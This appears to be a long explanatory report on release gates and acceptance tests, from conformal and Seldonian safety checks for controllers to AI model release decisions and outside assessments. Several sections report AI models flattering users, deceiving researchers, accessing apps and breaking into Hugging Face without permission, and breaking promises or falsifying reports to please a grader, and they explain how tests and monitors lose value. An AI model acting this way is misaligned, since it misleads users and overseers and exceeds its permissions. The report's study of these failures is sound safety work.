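The margin m comes from a method called conformal prediction. A safe policy has an error of zero, because overestimating its risk does no harm. An unsafe policy has an error of 1 minus its predicted risk. The researchers sort the 500 errors and set m to the 451st smallest, so a new policy from the same pool has at most a 10% chance of a larger error. If the gate deploys an unsafe policy, its predicted risk was at most 0.05 − m, so its error is at least 0.95 + m, which is larger than m. A new policy therefore has at most a 10% chance of being both unsafe and deployed.

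The guarantee limits the chance that a policy is both unsafe and deployed, so the share of deployed policies that are unsafe can be higher than an operator might expect. For example, the gate might deploy 40 out of 100 policies, and 8 of those 40 might be unsafe. Only 8% of all the policies are both unsafe and deployed, so the guarantee holds, but 20% of the deployed policies are unsafe. If only 8% of all the policies were unsafe, a gate that deployed every policy would also satisfy the guarantee.

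It also depends on four assumptions. The new policy must look as if it came from the same pool as the 500 calibration policies. The search, the neural network's training and the calibration must each use separate data. The neural network must stay fixed, and the acceptable probability of failure must be below 50%.

The assumption about the pool is the hardest to meet. The calibration policies came from 18 training configurations, each repeated with 28 random seeds, which Jang and colleagues call a practical approximation. They list selection bias among the things that break the assumption, and an operator would normally select the most promising of many policies to send to the gate.

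### What the 4.4% compares

For each method, the table shows the share of deployed policies that failed the contract, averaged over the two plants.

| Method | Treatment of the limit | False approvals |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | No constraint | 29.4% |
| PPO with multiplier | Constrained training | 14.2% |
| CPO | Constrained training | 12.8% |
| Robust planner | Constraints on predicted states | 11.2% |
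| Best rival gate in the table | Gate | 8.6% |
| New gate | Gate that can abstain | 4.4% |

The new gate's false-approval rate was 3.7% for the paper mill and 5.1% for the chemical plant. A gate only selects among finished policies, and this one abstained on the doubtful ones, 11.4% of the total, and passed those cases to another controller. Its roughly threefold advantage over constrained training therefore doesn't show that a gate protects the plant three times as well. When Jang and colleagues removed the option to abstain, false approvals rose to 16.4%, more than for either method of constrained training.

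When the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that every method reached a decision on 85% of policies, the new gate had 4.8% false approvals, compared with 11.8% for CPO, so its higher abstention rate doesn't explain the whole difference. Operators can use both methods, so a more useful experiment for them would be to train policies under a constraint and then put them through the gate. The results don't show how much either method would add to the other.

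The plant is also only as safe as its fallback when the gate abstains. The fallback was a robust planner with its limits tightened by 15%, and the ordinary robust planner failed the contract in 11.2% of cases. The tightened version may do better, but handing over to a trusted controller isn't automatically safer, so an operator should put the fallback through the same test.

A simpler, direct test like that of Jiang and Yang could approve a policy that failed no more than three of 152 runs drawn at random from the contract's conditions, with 95% confidence that it meets the 5% limit. It would need neither the neural network nor the calibration policies. Jang and colleagues recommend at least 500 test conditions per policy, so calibrating with 500 policies takes at least 250,000 simulated runs. Their more complex gate might still be better at recognising good policies from the same number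 of runs, but they list no direct test among their five alternative gates.

### When the plant no longer matches the contract

The gate became much less reliable when the real conditions differed from the contract. False approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2% at a mismatch of 10%, and to 19.4% at 30%. Recalibrating the gate as new results came in reduced the false approval rate at 30% mismatch to 9.2%, still about twice the original rate. Using a gate built for one plant on the other gave false approval rates of 12 to 15%.

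Nothing inside the gate shows that this has happened. The neural network still produces a predicted risk and the margin stays at its old value, so the gate keeps approving policies under a guarantee that no longer applies. The filter on the simulated vehicle with weak brakes failed visibly, in collisions, but a wrong approval by the gate becomes visible only once the policy is running the plant.

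If the contract specifies how noisy the sensors are and how long the controls take to respond, the operator can at least measure both and see when they leave the stated range. Jang and colleagues say that a plant outside its validated contract should trigger abstention or recalibration. They also recommend a period in shadow mode, in which the policy receives live data and proposes actions while another controller runs the plant. Shadow mode would also help because the guarantee applies only to the simulator, which may not match the mill well.

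### Seldonian algorithms: a constraint with a gate behind it

Training and testing can also be parts of a single algorithm. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a permitted risk δ. The algorithm must then satisfy:

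probability that it returns a solution with g ≤ 0 (or none at all) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm first splits the data in two. It uses one part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the coming test, which is a form of constrained training. It uses the other part, which played no role in choosing the candidate, to calculate an upper bound on g. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

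This message is a legitimate result. As UMass' *AI Safety* explains, a user may ask for several kinds of fairness that no system can satisfy together, or for high confidence from very little data. The same page says that the guarantee is a probability instead of a certainty because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could never act. An algorithm can still be too cautious, since one that never returns a solution satisfies the formula perfectly.

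The amount of data needed depends on how the algorithm calculates the bound. One option is Hoeffding's inequality, which for a rate of harm gives:

upper bound = observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ (2 × number of cases))

With δ at 0.05 and a limit of 5%, a candidate that caused no harm would need 600 test cases to pass. The calculation for the landing controllers required only 58 because it uses the fact that each landing is either safe or unsafe. Hoeffding's inequality needs more data because it works for any measure with a known range. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that strictly Seldonian algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical.

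The usual compromise is a "quasi-Seldonian" algorithm, which relies on approximations such as Student's t-test. These are reasonable with plenty of data but can fail badly with little. If 20 test cases contain no harm, the sample has no variation, so the t-test puts the upper bound on harm at zero and the candidate passes. But a candidate that harms 1 person in 10 has a 12% chance of producing 20 harmless cases, well over the permitted 5%.

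Thomas and colleagues tested their Seldonian algorithm on simulated diabetes treatment. The policy sets the insulin dose before each meal, and it must not make low blood sugar more common than under the existing treatment. They compared the algorithm with one that had a penalty for low blood sugar in its reward. This second algorithm used past data to estimate how well every policy would do and returned the one with the highest estimate. That policy often made low blood sugar more common, because the penalty couldn't correct errors in the estimates. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy in 200 trials, and it could improve on the existing treatment with one to five months of data.

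By the same calculation as for the landings, 200 trials without a failure put the true failure rate below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. The limit is modest, though, because it allows a new policy to cause as many dangerous episodes as the existing treatment does.

In a second experiment, Thomas and colleagues compared their approach with constraints without a gate. They used the records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict whether a student's university grades would be above a certain average, under five definitions of fairness between men and women. Two existing fairness algorithms each violated at least one definition when applied to new students, while the Seldonian algorithms satisfied all five. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that constraints can fail on new data. A held-out test catches such failures if the new data come from the same source. If a patient's metabolism changes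 after the test, the guarantee no longer covers the treatment.

### What a written contract lets an auditor check

An auditor can check a gate's arithmetic if its rule is precise enough, but not if a study only calls its controller "validated". In the landing study, Jiang and Yang report that the successful controller was approved after 74 landings. Under their rule, a controller with no failures passes at landing 58 and one with a single failure passes at landing 92, so no controller could pass at 74. The final result of 99 safe landings in 100 does pass, which suggests that only the reported stopping point is wrong.

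Rerunning the test is harder because, although the chemical plant's simulator is public, the paper mill's is proprietary. Jang and colleagues offer outsiders a synthetic substitute that reproduces 87% of the characteristics of the boundary between passing and failing.

A contract also has to deal with missing results and later changes. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for this, for companies that replace the language model or the tools behind an agent. The company fixes the acceptance criteria before anyone starts improving the agent. If a requirement really changes, the company issues a new version of the contract and doesn't count the difference as an improvement under the old one. It records corrections to the checking software separately, so that a better score can't come from an unrecorded change to the test.

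Every check ends in one of four states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pass | The evidence shows that the agent met the requirement |
| Fail | The evidence shows that it didn't |
| Unknown | The check ran, but the evidence is insufficient or contradictory |
| Not run | Nobody carried out the check |

Only a successful attempt counts as a pass, so an interrupted one does not. In one of the authors' own trials, with simulated web shops, usage quotas interrupted 132 of 171 attempts. If a company reported only the other 39, and the agent had succeeded in all of them, the result would look perfect. By the calculation used for the landings, it would still give only 87% confidence that the success rate is at least 95%.

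The measure can be too narrow. In a set of 60 synthetic financial records, five passed a check on the numbers but failed the reporting contract. An accountant can't use a correct figure if it appears under the wrong month or in the wrong unit, and training or selection on the numbers alone would not favor agents that get the month and unit right.

Liu and colleagues require the company to requalify the agent after a change. The company records the versions of the model, tools, data and checking software, and decides which requirements to preserve, transform, add or retire. It then repeats every check the change could affect, or all the checks if it can't tell which those are. If it repairs the agent after a failed test, it must use new cases in the next test.

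However, a single rerun may not show much. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment with seven models and three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). When the researchers swapped the harness, a median of 13% of tasks changed between pass and fail, and the figure was also 13% when they reran the same agent with nothing changed. An auditor therefore also needs repeated runs of the old configuration to attribute a new failure to the new harness. Liu and Liu's procedure as a whole is still a proposal, and they have yet to test whether it leads to more acceptable work at a given cost.

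European law will soon require part of this. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to test them before they go on the market or into service. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, so a provider may not pick its threshold after seeing the results. Providers must also manage risk continuously throughout the system's life, with regular reviews.

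The obligation does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists them as applying from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I.

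Article 9 may never apply directly to controllers like those in these studies. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts one group of regulated products, including aircraft, from most of the Act. For machinery, the requirements will move into the EU's machinery regulation under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, which also requires the authorities to take them into account when they write aviation rules.

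Where Article 9 does apply, it does not specify metrics or thresholds. Technical standards could set them, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and have published only one of the standards, on quality management. For now, a provider preparing for the law has to choose its own. A requirement of 95% safe landings would be as "prior defined" as one of 99.9%, and an auditor would have to argue about whether 95% suits an aircraft.

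## Frontier model releases: one gate that passed and one that blocked

The companies that build the most capable language models choose their own release criteria, run most of the tests themselves and decide whether a model has passed. Two such decisions at OpenAI had opposite results. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, passed its release checks, none of which tested for flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release because tests showed that it was deceptive and tended to exceed its instructions. OpenAI's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" leaves the threshold unclear to outsiders.

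### How flattery got into GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the failure in unusual detail. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them. Besides complimenting users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

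An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 on the primary signal and 0.8 on user ratings. Three separate changes each move 15% of the total weight from the primary signal to user ratings.

| Changes made | Weight on user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
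| None | 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| One | 15% | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Two | 30% | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| All three | 45% | 0.61 | 0.64 |

With any one or two of the changes, training still favours the frank answer, so testing each change separately would not reveal a problem. Training starts to favour the flattering answer at a weight of 40%. As with the crash penalties for cars, a designer could calculate this point in advance, but only after recognising that flattery should be measured.

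### Why the release checks missed it

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | How the model feels in conversation | Some said it felt slightly off |
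| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | No test for sycophancy |

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. The company also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. Its researchers had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. The expert testers didn't explicitly report sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

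OpenAI therefore had to weigh good measurements against a vague objection from experienced people. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said that launching was the wrong call.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Unlike a landing controller that passes a short test by luck, the model apparently passed because users did like it, so testing more users would only have confirmed the result. The test also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. If training makes a model better at earning approval, a test that measures approval will tend to show an improvement.

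OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the behaviour was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a release of a few days could affect many of them.

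Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even if an A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional early test phase with volunteers.

Under the new rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. The rule makes another false approval less likely, but it also makes the gate harder to audit. People outside the company can't check a tester's judgment that a model feels off the way they can check whether 99 safe landings in 100 meet a 95% requirement. They also can't tell whether testers applied the same standard to the next model.

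### The model that OpenAI shelved

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, says it was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the cancellation, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model.

The model fell short in two areas. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed what the company viewed as high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its task without checking back for directions. Gangwar reports that it tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and accessed apps without permission. Exceeding a task matters more for a model meant to work alone, because nobody may be watching when it happens.

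OpenAI made the decision using its own tests. Jain explained it publicly, although that doesn't establish who had the final say. Deception had become a reason to stop a release, as the company had promised after the GPT-4o update. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also had an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of a model.

The decision is fairly strong evidence that the gate can block a model. Cancelling a planned flagship release is expensive, and a company that wanted only the appearance of a gate would probably have found a cheaper way to create it. The decision is weaker evidence about where the threshold lies, because "didn't quite meet the bar" sounds like a near miss and "high levels of deception" sounds like a clear failure. An acceptance criterion would resolve this by giving the share of test tasks on which the model deceived someone, the highest acceptable share,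 and the test conditions.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI may have corrected the faults or changed its release threshold, or the new model may have behaved better for other reasons. Outsiders could tell which only if OpenAI published the threshold and both models' scores on the same test.

A release gate also doesn't cover what a model does before release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Shelving a model keeps it from customers, but its developer could still run it internally.

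OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate controls for each stage. Researchers contain models in isolated environments, test their alignment and monitor them closely during internal use, and add protections against misuse before public release. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Constantin reports that the monitoring increases computing needs by about 20% and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

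### Who can change the threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out rules for the most severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a model reaches a "High" capability threshold, OpenAI must not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Changes to the framework go through much the same process.

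Reaching a threshold obliges the company to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient, but doesn't block a release by itself. The leadership that wants to release the model makes that judgement. A board committee can object, but "sufficiently minimize" isn't a numerical standard it can hold the leadership to.

GPT-6 Astra, the model before the shelved one, tested these rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer while it raised their security standards. It restarted the largest run on 28 August. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era,"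 OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that by 3 September the model was out despite its Critical rating, with access in stages.

In the middle of this, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Constantin, the company's reason was that most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. That is plausible, and OpenAI also introduced stricter monitoring at the time. Still, revising a threshold just as a model reaches it invites the suspicion that the company based the new threshold on the model. To address that suspicion, OpenAI could follow Liu and colleagues' rule for deployment contracts by publishing the new criteria as a separate version and reporting how the model scored under both versions.

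An earlier revision drew the same kind of criticism. In April 2025, the month of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a risk to assess before release under the framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a mistake because language models had become so persuasive, and he wondered whether the company was chasing revenue. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the change to Fortune, partly because persuasion is difficult to evaluate in tests before release. That difficulty is a good reason not to rely on a weak test, but a gate that leaves out every risk that is hard to measure will miss problems like flattery.

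The April 2025 version of the framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the change adds little to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause. If a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. The company's board approved changes to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

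The reasoning behind such clauses is that if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, one careful company prevents little harm by holding back. But the least careful developer can then lower everyone's standards. Suppose two companies both require safeguards of strength 10, and a third releases a comparable model with safeguards of strength 5. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the first two could each go down to 6. Neither would have broken its own policy, but the public would be less protected than if both had stayed at 10.

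OpenAI now argues for thresholds shared by several companies. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that developers would have to show at each successive threshold that their safeguards are adequate before proceeding. OpenAI points out that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and describes its own pauses as a competitive disadvantage. The proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the check, which would be the hardest parts for competitors to agree on.

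The law already influences some of the definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties, while the Preparedness Framework is its own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the legal framework covers incidents that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. These figures define how severe the harm must be, but not how low its probability must be kept.

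Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This deployment gate blocks a whole group of models. Outsiders can easily see whether Anthropic keeps to the pause, but to judge whether it ends the pause at the right time, they would need a measure of the filters' performance and a target set beforehand.

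### What outside assessors may see and publish

If a company sets its own threshold, an outside assessor can at least check whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that this check can't be entirely public because some safety information could help malicious users and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives assessors deep access and has them publish reasoned conclusions.

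In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company can't veto METR's conclusions.

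A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The table compares two of these pilots with METR's recent study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The terms come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Further details come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

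| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | About fifteen interviews; data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected alignment tests |
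| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor may disclose about redactions | Whether they happened and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

METR could publish the main conclusions of its study freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other AI developers. That is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, since faster competitors would have less time to develop safeguards. But readers have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. The wrong stopping point in the landing study came to light only because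 the rule and the results were public, and readers can't check redacted figures in the same way.

The case also shows why assessors need to see the private version of a company's report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and judged it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

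A strict test of whether the factor was less than 2 would have been inconclusive. In the November study, METR used one benchmark index to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny adds that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. A gate like the one for landing controllers would leave such a case undecided, so a company that writes "not yet by a factor of 2" is treating an undecided result as a pass.

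METR was more critical of the evidence about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In October 2026 it published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, as Anthropic had said, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

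A conclusion that rests on models' limited capabilities stops holding as the models improve. Anthropic could use the same methods to pass the next model through the same gate, but with much weaker support for its conclusion. A reader who sees only the shared conclusion, "low risk", would miss this.

The OpenAI pilots are more limited than their announcement led people to expect. In September, chief executive Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce states that its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks conversations with staff help assessors discover what they have overlooked.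 Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, said Altman had overpromised and that the company wanted to quietly abandon the promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit credible assessors but finds that the terms fall short of the promise.

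Access to staff matters because of cases like GPT-4o. The test results from April 2025 showed good scores and satisfied users, but some testers thought something was off, and an assessor would have had to ask them to learn of this warning. METR's planned work at OpenAI comes closer to this kind of search, because it will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

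The publication rules could be a bigger obstacle for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. So if OpenAI shelves a model but keeps using it internally, the committee could learn how far the model fell short of the required standard, but the public could not.

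## How a check loses its value: training on it, retrying it, recognising it

A developer can make a release test less informative without changing it. A model trained on the test may learn only to pass it. If the developer tries many models and keeps one that passes, that model may have passed by luck. A model that can tell a test from normal use may behave well only in the test. In each case, the developer may wrongly approve the model and can't tell from the score alone.

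### Selecting with a test and training on it

Suppose a developer wants an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend. An argument for keeping the alignment test out of training rests on three premises:

1. The developer has a list of training ideas, of which 10% produce an aligned model.
2. The test is right 90% of the time either way, so 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.
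3. The test is easy to get around, because a small change is enough to make a failing misaligned model pass.

If the developer trains 1,000 models with ideas picked at random, 100 are aligned and 900 are not. The check passes 90 of the aligned models and 90 of the misaligned ones. A developer who keeps training new models until one passes therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one. Since 18% of models pass, this takes five or six attempts on average.

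Suppose the developer penalises models during training for failing the test. By the third premise, training can remove the penalty with a small change that leaves the model misaligned. Nearly all 1,000 models then pass, but still only about 100 are aligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. This half of the argument is a plausible guess about how training behaves, whereas the 50% follows from the first two premises by arithmetic. Over-optimised harm scores, which keep improving while the answers get worse, are a known example of this problem.

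Selecting models with a weak test helps little. If 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Passing seven such tests would raise that chance to 56%, but only if the tests' errors were independent, which is unlikely when the same people wrote them.

The 50% also depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will always get a pass eventually, so the pass alone leaves the chance that the model is aligned at 10%. If we also know the number of earlier failures, the chance is 50% for a pass at the first attempt, 10% after one failure, and about 1% after two, so a developer who reports only the final pass leaves out the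 most useful evidence.

### When training on the test is the better choice

The argument assumes that training on the test leaves the share of aligned models unchanged. But it could also raise that share, and then the answer depends on two numbers:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models)

| Use of the test | Aligned before the test | Ratio of pass rates | Aligned among models that pass |
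|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Training, with no effect on alignment | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Training, with some effect | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| Training, with a large effect | 60% | 1 | 60% |

In the last row, every model passes the test, which makes it useless, but the developer is still better off than with selection alone. This could happen if the developer applies the penalty early, while the model is too weak to fake a result, and the habits the model forms then survive later training.

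Cost can also favour training on the test. Selection requires throwing away four or five models for each one kept, and a company may be unwilling to discard that many expensive runs. If it can afford only one run, the model has an 82% chance of failing, and if it fails, only about a 1% chance of being aligned. Such a company has more to gain from improving its first attempt. It could also use the test on cheaper runs to find out which ideas to drop.

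So neither "never train on a test" nor "always train on it" is right in general. But once developers have trained on a test, they can no longer use it to find out which row of the table applies. They need a second test that played no part in training and whose pass rates don't simply follow those of the first.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

Keeping one test out of training may not be enough, because a model can learn from its other tasks to work out and provide what is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell such a model from an aligned one by its behaviour.

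Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of one training run, which included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented memos, news articles and similar documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these two goals. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, so the copies had no example of a model's behaviour to imitate.

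Each copy then worked on a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader wants the task finished | Believes the grader wants honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

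The late version kept its promise 91% of the time under one belief and 13% under the other. A developer testing it for honesty would get a good result whenever the model believed the test rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

Højmark and colleagues also tested style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the models don't seem to have just become more obedient to whatever they had read. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

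The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It correctly identified the models that pleased the grader and the leadership, but was less reliable for the one that pleased users. They also tried it on two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training by Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Cheating had raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

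The main result comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Because the run had no safety training, it doesn't show how the released o3 would behave. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, although this would explain the trend only if it affected late versions more than early ones. Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could track the difference during training as an early warning of cheating. Like any other check, the difference would presumably lose its value if developers then trained models to reduce it.

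More generally, penalising a model for whatever a monitor flags can hide the behaviour instead of removing it.

### Twenty attempts at the same gate

The gate for landing controllers approves a controller that lands safely at least 99 times in 100. A controller whose true rate is exactly 95% does this about 3.7% of the time. If its developer may enter it again after each failure, with 100 new landings every time, the chance of at least one pass after k attempts is:

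1 − (1 − 0.037)^k

| Attempts | True rate 95% | True rate 93% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 17% | 3% |
| 10 | 31% | 6% |
| 20 | 53% | 11% |
| 50 | 85% | 26% |

The 93% controller clearly fails the requirement, but it has about a one in four chance of being approved within 50 attempts. A much worse controller gains little from retrying. One with a true rate of 90% has less than a 1% chance of passing within 20 attempts.

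The remedy for repeated tests of the same controller is to add up the results. After 20 attempts there are 2,000 landings, of which about 100 failed, and nobody who sees all of them would approve the controller. The operator can also make each test stricter. If each test required about 123 landings without a failure, a controller that lands successfully 95% of the time would have a chance near 3.7% of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

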